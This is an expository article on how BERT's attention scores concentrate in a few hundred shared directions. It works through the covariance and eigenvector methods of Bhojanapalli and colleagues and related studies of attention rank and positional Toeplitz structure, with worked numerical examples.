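# Low-dimensional structure in BERT's attention scores, and how far layers, training stages, model sizes and datasets share it

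## Attention scores in BERT and the linear algebra needed to study them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. It turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage into a vector. Each vector reflects the whole passage, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". For every ordered pair of tokens, an attention score sets how strongly the first token's vector draws on the second. In *Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) measured these scores across a large body of English text. They found that the scores vary mostly along a few hundred directions out of more than sixteen thousand, and that different layers, and even models of different sizes, largely share those directions.

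### What BERT is

BERT is an encoder that outputs vectors, unlike the decoder models behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting each word from the words to its left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it mainly to fill in missing words. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces 80% of those with a mask marker. Because the marker doesn't appear after this training, the procedure replaces another 10% of the chosen tokens with random words and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the original tokens from the context on both sides. In a second task, the model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. The training text contained 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. Users could then adapt the model to a narrower task, such as question answering,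 by adding one output layer and training a little further.

Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a special token, CLS, at the front and another, SEP, after each stretch of text. Every token then starts out as a sum of three learned vectors, which *Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings* (2020) writes as

$$x_i = t_i + s_i + w_i$$

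where $t_i$ stands for the token itself, $s_i$ for the stretch of text it belongs to, and $w_i$ for its position in the input. Attention needs the position vector because it is otherwise blind to order: shuffle the tokens, and the same scores come out, shuffled in the same way.

The original 2017 transformer, on which BERT builds, used fixed sine and cosine waves to encode position, whereas BERT learns its position vectors from data. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) found that neighbouring positions have similar vectors, but with an obvious break at position 128. Devlin and colleagues had run 90% of the training steps on inputs of 128 tokens and only the last 10% on inputs of 512, so the vectors for later positions were trained far less.

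This design is now historical. ModernBERT, the successor introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), takes inputs of 8,192 tokens, and instead of using learned position vectors, it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *UltraBERT* (2026) reports that encoders have developed more slowly than decoder models since BERT but are still widely used in information retrieval. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends encoders where the input has a bounded length and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score.

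### From token vectors to attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the form of attention that BERT uses. Its basic unit is the head, which has three learned matrices. For an input of $n$ tokens, a head works in four steps.

1. It multiplies each token's vector by the three matrices, which gives the token a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In BERT each of these is $d = 64$ numbers long.
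2. It takes the dot product of every query with every key and divides by $\sqrt{d}$. The result, $a_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, is the attention score of token $i$ for token $j$. With the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the keys as the rows of $K$, all the scores together form the $n \times n$ score matrix $A = QK^\top / \sqrt{d}$.
3. It passes each row of $A$ through the softmax function, $\alpha_{ij} = e^{a_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{a_{il}}$. This turns scores, which can be negative, into attention weights, which cannot, and which sum to one along the row.
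4. It outputs, for each token $i$, the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

The division in the second step keeps the scores from growing with $d$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so its typical size is $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 64$ this is 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ brings it back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, large dot products would push the softmax into regions where its gradients are very small.

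Suppose one token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three others. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights, since only differences within a row matter. Part of a score matrix therefore has no effect on the head's output, so two heads' scores can differ without any difference in behaviour.

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the resulting vectors go into the next layer. From the second layer on, each token's vector contains information about other tokens, so an attention score can depend on much more than two tokens and their positions.

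Bhojanapalli and colleagues worked with three sizes of BERT. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Model | Length of token vector | Layers | Heads per layer | Score matrices per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 768 | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| BERT-large | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 384 |

BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. For a text of 128 tokens, each score matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, so BERT-base computes about 2.4 million scores in total.

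### Covariance, eigenvectors and projection

Nobody can inspect so many numbers for millions of texts. Principal component analysis, the standard tool for summarising them, finds the few directions along which the data vary most. An example with two scores is enough to show every part of the method.

Say that a head gives two scores to each of four texts: (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). On a graph the four points lie stretched along the diagonal, because the two scores tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix records this. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the two scores, here (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5 for both, and its off-diagonal entry is the average of their product, here 3:

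$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Multiplying $C$ by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The eigenvalues add up to 10, which is also the average squared length of the four points. The direction (1, 1), in which both scores move together, therefore accounts for 80% of the total, and (1, −1), in which they move in opposite directions, accounts for 20%.

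Projecting a point onto a direction means replacing it with the nearest point on the line through the origin in that direction. Suppose two texts have the score pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3). Projecting (3, 1) onto the direction (1, 1) gives (2, 2) and leaves a remainder of (1, −1), and the squared lengths add up, since 10 = 8 + 2. The split is the same for (1, 3), so keeping only the projections stores one number per text instead of two and retains 80% of the total squared length. Projecting onto the horizontal axis, which keeps the first score and drops the second, retains only 50%, because 9 + 1 = 10 of the total 20 remains.

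The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the line closest to the data. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive this result and extend it to more dimensions, showing that the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the $k$-dimensional space closest to the data. In their example, which uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, the first direction captured 78.8% of the variance and amounted to overall size, while the second captured 16.7% and reflected an aspect of shape. They warn that with many variables, the directions often become hard to interpret.

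Textbook covariance subtracts the average from the data first. In the example the average is zero, so this changes nothing. If we add 10 to every score, $C$ stays the same as long as we subtract the average. If we don't, its entries become 105 and 103, its eigenvalues become 208 and 2, and the first direction's share rises from 80% to 99%, even though the texts differ from one another as much as before. Bhojanapalli and colleagues leave the average in because they want to know what space the scores themselves occupy, so "variation" in their results includes whatever is constant across texts. Jolliffe and Cadima report that the two versions often have very similar eigenvectors, but the shares can differ, as they do in the example.

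The same mathematics applies to 16,384 scores as to two. A 128 × 128 score matrix, written out row by row, is a list of 16,384 numbers, or one point in a 16,384-dimensional space. An eigenvector in that space is also a list of 16,384 numbers, so it can be rearranged into a 128 × 128 table. A direction is therefore a pattern of scores, and a head's scores on a given text can contain that pattern strongly, weakly or with its sign reversed.

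### Which score matrices occur

The number of possible 128-token inputs has more than 500 digits, and a head could in principle produce an enormous variety of score matrices from them. Because queries and keys are only 64 numbers long, each score matrix has rank at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. This limit applies to each matrix separately, so a collection of low-rank matrices can still span the entire space. For example, a matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank 1, and 16,384 such matrices, each with its entry in a different position, are enough to do so.

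Real text is a tiny, structured part of all possible input. Which score matrices do trained heads produce on it? Do heads in the second and eleventh layers, or in BERT-base and BERT-large, produce their matrices from the same set of patterns?

The answers bear on what a transformer computes, because attention is the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, treats circuits, which are combinations of heads and feed-forward networks working together, as the basis of transformer computation. If a few hundred patterns are enough to describe the scores, then much of how tokens affect one another is fixed by training, and the input text sets only the proportions of the patterns. If the layers also share the patterns, describing one head's scores partly describes every other head's. A small remainder could still matter a great deal,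 because the link between a pronoun and the name it refers to may depend on one entry in 16,384.

Most early work on BERT's attention studied one head at a time. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the 144 heads in BERT-base as a simple parser that links each word to the other word with the largest attention weight. Some heads were accurate on a particular grammatical relation. One in layer 8 matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a rule that always picks the next word. Another matched direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that picks a word at a fixed distance. No head could parse in general. The best reached 34.5% over all relations, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head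 scored 70.4% and the next-word rule 70.2%, so a high score alone doesn't show that a head tracks grammar rather than position.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues found in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) that a limited set of attention patterns recurs across heads, and that disabling certain heads improved results on some tasks. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) lists the five types they identified (vertical, diagonal, vertical-diagonal, block and heterogeneous) and reports observing the same five. However, sorting heads into types cannot measure how much of their variation two heads share.

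Later research has also studied parts of attention heads rather than whole heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into directions with separate roles. It takes these directions from a model's learned weight matrices, whereas the 2021 study takes them from attention scores computed on real text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) divides first-layer attention into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content.

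In their preprint, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, all at Google Research, pooled the raw scores of many heads over a whole corpus and examined their covariance. They used no grammatical labels and did not study the linguistic role of any head. They trained their own models with the public BERT code on English Wikipedia and the Books dataset, using 128-token inputs and 450,000 steps of 1,024 inputs each. This makes about 461 million inputs, compared with 256 million in the original recipe, which had a million steps of 256 inputs each. They also left out the original's final phase on 512-token inputs. Their figures therefore describe models very similar, but not identical, to the BERT that Google released in 2018, and cover only English text.

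## How the score covariance is built and how concentrated its spectrum is

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran their trained BERT-base on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, in inputs of 128 tokens, and collected the scores of all 144 heads before softmax. Counting only one token per word, that is about 19.5 million inputs and 2.8 billion score matrices. They combined these into one covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues show how many directions the scores occupy.

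### From score matrices to one covariance matrix

The construction has four steps.

1. Write the rows of each score matrix one after another. The 128 × 128 table that head $h$ of layer $l$ produces on input $X$ becomes a vector $a_X^{l,h}$ of 16,384 numbers.
2. Take the outer product of this vector with itself. The result is a table with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, which holds the product of every score with every other score.
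3. Average these tables over all heads, layers and inputs.
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the average.

For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the average is the score covariance

$$C = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_X^{l,h}\,\big(a_X^{l,h}\big)^\top\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_X$ stands for the average over inputs.

Each of the 268 million entries in $C$ is the average product of two scores, such as the fifth token's score for the fourth and the ninth token's score for the eighth. The entry is large and positive if the two scores tend to be high together. Each diagonal entry is the average square of a single score, so the diagonal adds up to the sum of squared scores in a score matrix, averaged over heads and texts. The eigenvalues add up to the same total, which is the energy. If a direction has 5% of the energy, projecting every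 score matrix onto it keeps 5% of the sum of all squared scores.

The average does not distinguish between heads, so a pattern that one head produces in every text can have the same eigenvalue as a pattern that all 144 heads produce in one text out of 144. The formula also does not put the heads on a common scale, so a head whose scores are ten times as large as another's contributes a hundred times as much energy, and the leading directions will fit it much more closely.

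### Two hundred directions out of 16,384

In BERT-base, the 200 largest eigenvalues, 1.2% of the total, hold about 90% of the energy (reported as more than 90% in one part of the paper and "almost 90%" in another). Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar concentration in single layers and in the larger model.

With the 200 directions fixed in advance, 200 coefficients can approximate a score matrix of 16,384 entries while keeping at least 90% of the energy. The error can still be sizeable. It has up to 10% of the energy, and because energy is measured in squares, its typical size is up to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the typical size of a score.

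The 90% is also an average over heads. If all 144 heads had equal energy, each would account for 0.7% of the total, so 14 of them could lie entirely outside the leading subspace and it would still contain at least 90% of the energy. Even more heads could lie outside it if their scores were small.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared four input lengths and report that the number of important directions stays relatively small even though the dimension grows with the square of the length. Their plot shows energy against the fraction of eigenvalues rather than their number. A constant fraction would mean a rapidly growing number, as the last column of this table shows. All the table's figures follow from the definition of $C$.

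| Input length | Scores per matrix | Entries in the score covariance | Storage at 4 bytes per entry | Same fraction as 200 of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 268 million | 1.1 GB | 200 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 17 GB | 800 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 69 billion | 275 GB | 3,200 |

They did not compute the spectrum at 512 tokens, the maximum length BERT accepts, because a covariance matrix with some 68 billion entries was impractical. A smaller matrix could be used instead. The matrix of dot products between data points has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the sum of their outer products, a relation that Honeine (2014) uses in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*. The size of the dot-product matrix depends only on the number of data points. With one randomly chosen head from each of 20,000 texts, it would have 400 million entries at any input length, and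 its leading eigenvalues would estimate those of $C$ with some sampling error.

### Why a full-rank matrix can take up a single direction

"Low rank" can refer to one score matrix or to the covariance of many, and the two are easy to confuse. An example with two-token inputs separates them. Suppose a head produces the score matrix $A_1$ on half of its inputs and $A_2$ on the other half:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

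In $A_1$ each token has a high score for itself, and in $A_2$ for the other token. Written out row by row, the matrices are (2, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the average of their outer products is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by (1, 0, 0, 1) gives (4, 0, 0, 4), so this direction has eigenvalue 4. Multiplying $C$ by (0, 1, 1, 0) gives the same vector, so that direction has eigenvalue 1. The other two eigenvalues are zero. The self-attending pattern therefore has 80% of the energy and the other pattern has 20%. The two patterns occur equally often, so the difference comes entirely from the size of their scores.

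The matrix $A_1$ has rank 2, the maximum for its size, because neither row is a multiple of the other. Yet it lies along only one of the four directions, so one coefficient describes it exactly. If the head produced only multiples of $A_1$, the score covariance would have a single non-zero eigenvalue, even though every non-zero score matrix would have full rank. Conversely, matrices with one non-zero entry have rank 1, but a collection of them can span the whole space, as noted earlier. Bhojanapalli and colleagues make the same distinction, and their 200 directions describe how score matrices vary across texts and heads, not the rank of any one matrix.

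The two quantities are linked only if different score matrices are built from the same parts. A matrix of rank $p$ is a sum of $p$ patterns, each the outer product of a profile over the query positions and a profile over the key positions. If a head used the same $p$ query profiles and $p$ key profiles on every text, its score matrices would span at most $p^2$ directions, or 100 for $p = 10$. If the profiles change with the text, low rank does not limit the number of directions in this way.

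### Measurements of single matrices

Researchers have measured the rank of single attention matrices more often than the covariance of many. They usually use the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns of the kind just described. Each pattern's strength is called its singular value, and the squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

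Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, computed the singular values of attention weights in 12- and 24-layer versions of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They took the weights after softmax for inputs of 512 tokens and averaged the results over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and film reviews. Every layer and head had a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones, and the concentration was stronger in the higher layers. Their curves add up the singular values, not their squares, so the percentages are not comparable with shares of energy. They also proved that a low-rank approximation exists, but the theorem holds for any queries, keys and values, so it doesn't show what training or language contributes.

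They tested this in practice with a model that compresses the 512 keys and values of each head to 128. It averaged 91.75 on four language tasks, compared with 92.25 for RoBERTa-base. The compression matrices were the same for every text, but the model learned them during training, so the result does not show that RoBERTa's existing attention could be compressed the same way with as little loss.

Recent measurements of scores before softmax come mostly from decoder models. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) examined five of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Mistral-7B, on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. Lee first subtracted the mean from each row of a score matrix, which does not affect the softmax output. In the median head, 2 to 11 singular components, depending on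 the model, then held 90% of the variance, out of the 64 or 128 that the head size allows. GPT-2, which has learned position vectors like BERT, needed only 2, while the four models that rotate queries and keys needed 8 to 11. One model with learned position vectors is not enough to show that they cause the difference. Lee's companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), extends the measurements to 16 models. The top 20 components held 98% of the variance at a length of 256 tokens and 96% at lengths of 512 to 1,024.

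When Lee kept only the ten strongest components, which hold 90% to 98% of the variance in the median head, the absolute changes in a row's attention weights added up to a median of 0.31 to 0.46. Since the weights in a row sum to one, increases and decreases balance, so half of that total, about 16% to 23% of the attention, moved to different tokens. Where a head attends can therefore change noticeably even when most of the variance is kept.

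Lee concludes that the low-rank projection changes with every context. This could be true even with a fixed set of 200 directions, because Lee's projections act on the 64 or 128 numbers that make up a key, whereas the directions in the BERT study are patterns over pairs of positions. A head could use different dimensions of its keys on different texts and still produce the same positional patterns. Lee also inferred the change from the learned weights and did not directly compare the projections for different texts.

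The measurements in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, by Li and Yao (2026) use two definitions of rank that give small singular values less than full credit. If a matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

and its entropy rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_r \sigma_r}$$

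The stable rank and the entropy rank both equal $k$ when a matrix has $k$ equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero. They can differ widely when one singular value is much larger than many small ones. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01 and an entropy rank of 20.

On Wikipedia text, Li and Yao found that both ranks of GPT-2's score matrices stay moderate instead of growing in proportion to input length. This is partly because GPT-2's queries and keys have 64 dimensions, which limits the rank of a score matrix to 64 however long the input is. But the typical values are modest even compared with that limit.

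Softmax removes the limit because it transforms every entry nonlinearly. At 1,024 tokens, Li and Yao report a median stable rank of 1.18 for GPT-2's attention weights and a median entropy rank of 314, about five times what the scores could reach. A stable rank of 1.18 means that a single component accounts for about 85% of the summed squares, while the high entropy rank reflects a long tail of weak components. Whether attention weights have "low rank" therefore depends on which measure is used. Stable rank also varies by head. In a typical GPT-2 layer, the highest median among the 12 heads was about four times the lowest.

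Li and Yao also show that the singular values of the scores do not determine those of the weights. If every entry of a score matrix is the same, all tokens receive equal attention and the weights have rank 1. A matrix with a single non-zero entry on the diagonal can have the same singular values, but after softmax one token attends mostly to itself while the others spread their attention evenly, so the weights have rank 2. In ordinary models, the singular values also differ between stages of the calculation. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), they fall off moderately for query-key products, steeply for exponentiated scores, and less steeply for normalised weights.

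These results neither confirm nor contradict the BERT finding, because they concern single matrices, mostly in other models, and a collection of such matrices could occupy a few directions or thousands.

### What the heads' average patterns contribute

The score covariance is computed without subtracting the mean, so a head that produced the same scores for every text would still add energy to $C$. How much of the spectrum could come from such fixed patterns?

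The answer requires splitting $C$ into two parts. Number the heads from 1 to $N$, where $N = LH$, and write $m_h$ for the average of head $h$'s flattened score matrices over all texts. This is the head's mean pattern. On any particular text, the head's scores equal the mean pattern plus a deviation, $a_X^h = m_h + (a_X^h - m_h)$. When we multiply out the outer product and average over texts, the cross terms vanish, because the deviations average to zero. This leaves

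$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[a_X^h (a_X^h)^\top\big] = W_h + m_h m_h^\top$$

where $W_h$ is the ordinary covariance of head $h$, with its mean subtracted. Honeine gives the same identity for data in general. Averaging over the heads, we get

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} W_h + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} m_h m_h^\top$$

The average of the $W_h$ is the within-head covariance, and it contains everything in the scores that depends on the text. The other sum is built only from the heads' mean patterns, one per head, so its rank is at most the number of heads, which is 72 in BERT-small, 144 in BERT-base and 384 in BERT-large.

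These limits are close to the size of the reported result. If each head in BERT-base produced the same scores for every input, the score covariance would have at most 144 non-zero eigenvalues, and the top 200 directions would hold all the energy. In BERT-large, such fixed patterns could fill 384 directions, including all of the top 200. Differences between heads alone could therefore produce a concentrated spectrum.

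The two-token example shows that we can't determine from the score covariance alone how much of the energy comes from the heads' mean patterns and how much from dependence on the text. In that example, one head produced $A_1$ on half of the texts and $A_2$ on the rest. Its mean pattern is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), with a squared length of 2.5, so half of the total energy of 5 comes from the mean pattern and half from dependence on the text. If two heads replace it, one always producing $A_1$ and the other always $A_2$, the score covariance is the same, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. But the text now has no influence on the scores, so all of the energy comes from the mean patterns.

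BERT's heads respond to the text, since Clark and colleagues found heads that track grammatical relations. The scores probably also have substantial mean patterns, because the position vectors are the same in every text, the input always starts with the same special token, and some heads regularly attend to a neighbouring token. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not report how the energy divides between these mean patterns and the variation from text to text, which is the important quantity here.

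To isolate how the scores depend on the text, one has to subtract each head's own mean pattern $m_h$. A standard principal component analysis of the pooled scores subtracts only the overall mean, which is the average of all the $m_h$. This leaves the differences between the heads' mean patterns, which can span up to 143 directions in BERT-base.

### The row-mean check

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the effect of a different mean. Patterns that are constant along each row, which softmax ignores, form a 128-dimensional space, with one dimension per row, and could in principle have accounted for many of the 200 leading directions. The team had kept the row means in the main analysis partly because they also wanted to estimate score matrices from only some of the entries, in which case the row means would be unknown.

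For the check, they subtracted each row's mean from every score matrix and recomputed the score covariance. The new spectrum was largely similar to the original. In the original covariance, the row means had about half as much energy as the first eigenvector. They call this negligible, but that depends on the first eigenvalue's share of the total, which they plot but do not state. The similar spectrum is stronger evidence, and it rules out that the concentration mostly reflects differences in row means, which have no effect on attention.

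However, the check does not remove the heads' mean patterns. Subtracting row means is the same linear operation on every score matrix, so a head's new mean pattern is the old one with its row means subtracted. If a head gives high scores to the next token in every text, the next token still stands out after the subtraction. A mean pattern disappears only if it is constant along each row, meaning the head's average scores favour no position over any other.

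For the two heads that ignore their input, the subtraction turns (2, 0, 0, 2) into (1, −1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The energy falls from 5 to 2.5. All the remaining energy comes from mean patterns, and it now lies in a single direction.

The published spectrum does limit how widely the text-dependent part can spread. Let $s$ be the share of the energy that belongs to the mean patterns. Adding the mean-pattern term to the within-head covariance can only raise eigenvalues or leave them unchanged. Beyond the 200th, the eigenvalues of the within-head covariance therefore add up to no more than those of $C$, which is less than 10% of the total energy. The within-head covariance has a share $1 - s$ of the total, so its own top 200 directions must hold more than

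$$1 - \frac{0.1}{1 - s}$$

of its energy. If the mean patterns have half of the total, this comes to 80%, and the dependence on text is itself concentrated in a few hundred directions. If they have 80%, the guarantee drops to 50%. At 90% it drops to zero, and the published figure would be compatible with text-dependent variation spread over thousands of directions.

Finding $s$ would only require computing one average score matrix per head and comparing its squared entries with the total energy. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, made a similar measurement for the attention weights of a 124-million-parameter decoder, computing how far each head departs from its own mean pattern. Halfway through training, they fixed the patterns of the quarter of heads that varied least, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.77%.

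## What the leading directions look like: diagonal patterns and word position

Bhojanapalli and colleagues rearranged the five leading eigenvectors of BERT-base and of BERT-large into 128 × 128 tables and plotted them. In both models, the plots mostly show shifted diagonals, which are stripes parallel to the main diagonal. Eigenvectors computed from single rows look similar when stacked.

### What a shifted diagonal means

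With four tokens, the simplest shifted diagonal is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows stand for queries and columns for keys, so here every token has a high score for the token just before it. A stripe three places above the main diagonal would mean a high score for the token three places to the right. Such a pattern depends only on the distance between two tokens, not on the words or their place in the passage. In a given head, the pattern raises the scores at that distance if its coefficient is positive and lowers them if it is negative.

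An eigenvector need not match the score pattern of any single head. Suppose that in every text one head gives a score of 2 to the previous token and 1 to the next, while a second head does the reverse. The leading eigenvector then weights both neighbours equally and accounts for 90% of the energy. The second eigenvector gives the two neighbours opposite signs and accounts for the other 10%. Each head's pattern is exactly a weighted sum of the two eigenvectors, but matches neither one alone.

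The evidence for diagonal patterns is visual. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not report how much of each eigenvector lies on its diagonals, and they show only five of the 200 leading directions.

### The four terms of an attention score

BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, and this is the obvious place to look for the origin of the diagonals. Write $c_i$ for the content of token $i$ (the vectors for the token itself and its stretch of text) and $p_i$ for its position vector. Combine a head's query and key matrices into one matrix, $M = W_Q W_K^\top / \sqrt{d}$. With vectors written as rows, the first-layer score is then

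$$a_{ij} = (c_i + p_i)\,M\,(c_j + p_j)^\top = c_i M c_j^\top + c_i M p_j^\top + p_i M c_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

The first term compares the query's word with the key's word, the second compares the query's word with the key's position, and the third compares the query's position with the key's word. The fourth, $p_i M p_j^\top$, depends only on the two positions. Once training has fixed $M$ and the position vectors, this term is the same for every input, so it contributes only to the head's mean pattern and adds nothing to the within-head covariance.

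The expansion leaves out the normalisation that BERT applies to each summed vector before the first layer. This normalisation rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the word, so in practice the position-position term varies a little with the text.

Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted the four terms for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms looked uniform, which suggests that the absolute positions that matter to a word depend little on which word it is. To test this, they trained models of BERT-base size and found that removing the mixed terms did no harm. A version with all four terms and separate matrices for words and positions averaged 83.64 on the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark, and a version without the mixed terms averaged 83.81.

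Dropping the mixed terms also makes the positional part of each head easy to see, because that part no longer depends on the sentence. In a model that treated [CLS] separately as well, Ke and colleagues found five main patterns among the 12 heads: attending globally, locally, broadly, to previous positions and to following positions. The model learned all five from random starting values. Local attention and attention to previous or following positions appear as bands on or beside the main diagonal, much like the leading eigenvectors of BERT.

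### Why position vectors produce diagonals

Nothing in the formula forces $p_i M p_j^\top$ to depend on distance alone. With arbitrary position vectors it could be any table of rank 64 or less. The waves of the original transformer show how the dependence on distance can arise. For each frequency $\omega$, the vector for position $i$ contains the pair $(\sin \omega i, \cos \omega i)$. The dot product of the pairs for positions $i$ and $j$ is

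$$\sin \omega i \,\sin \omega j + \cos \omega i \,\cos \omega j = \cos \omega (i - j)$$

The term for each frequency depends only on the difference between the two positions. The sum over frequencies does too, as the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes, so the table of dot products is a Toeplitz matrix, constant along every diagonal.

All the cosines peak at $i = j$, which gives a stripe on the main diagonal. $M$ can shift this stripe by rotating each pair. If it rotates the pair with frequency $\omega$ by an angle of $\omega\Delta$ in the right direction, the term becomes $\cos \omega(i - j - \Delta)$, and all frequencies peak where the key is $\Delta$ places before the query. With $\Delta = 1$, a head could therefore attend to the previous token without any information about words. This calculation assumes an idealised $M$. An $M$ that mixes different frequencies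 would also produce tables that are not Toeplitz.

BERT learns its position vectors, so whether they behave like waves has to be tested. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, multiplied every position vector with every other in several models and examined the resulting tables. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variance among a table's entries that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix explains. To get that matrix, one replaces the entries of each diagonal with their average. An $R^2$ of 1 means the table is exactly Toeplitz.

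All the models they examined showed some Toeplitz structure, which became clearer with longer training. BERT showed less of it than its successors RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In most versions of BERT, the structure was much more pronounced among the first 128 positions, which matches the break Wang and Chen found. In the versions that distinguish capital letters, the vectors for positions 385 to 512 looked almost untrained. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used 128-token inputs for training and their main analysis, so the later positions do not affect those results.

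The regularity of position vectors matters here only if attention uses it. Wennberg and Henter tested this in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights. They recomputed the first-layer scores with every word vector replaced by the average over the vocabulary, so that only position could affect them. The resulting tables were again close to Toeplitz. In the heads they plotted in detail, five different rows had nearly the same profile when aligned at the diagonal, with peaks at short distances. Some of the 12 heads barely responded to position.

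These tables approximate the first-layer mean patterns that the score covariance includes, but they come from ALBERT. For BERT itself, Wennberg and Henter show only the products of position vectors. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites 2023 work that supports the link in another relative of BERT, RoBERTa, which learned wave-like position vectors that help give nearby tokens high scores.

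Wennberg and Henter also replaced ALBERT's positional information with a Toeplitz matrix added to each head's scores and described by at most 15 numbers. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 78.8% without positional information, 81.6% with the Toeplitz matrices and 83.8% in the ordinary model. On SST-2, which tests sentiment, the matrices raised accuracy only from 85.1% to 86.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary model. The comparison puts the Toeplitz matrices at a disadvantage, because the model's other weights had been trained with conventional position vectors and adapted to the matrices only during training on each task.

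Diagonal eigenvectors do not by themselves prove that fixed positional terms are responsible, because grammatically related words also tend to be certain distances apart. For example, a head that links determiners to their nouns gives high scores mostly to words one or two places to the right, and such pairs can occur anywhere in a passage. Averaged over millions of texts, these scores also fall on diagonals, even though each one depends on the words.

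### Position in the later layers

The four-term expansion with BERT's input vectors holds only in the first layer, while the global score covariance averages over all of them. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, extended the idea to every layer. They took the vector $h_{c,t}$ that a layer produces for position $t$ of text $c$ and split it into four parts:

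$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

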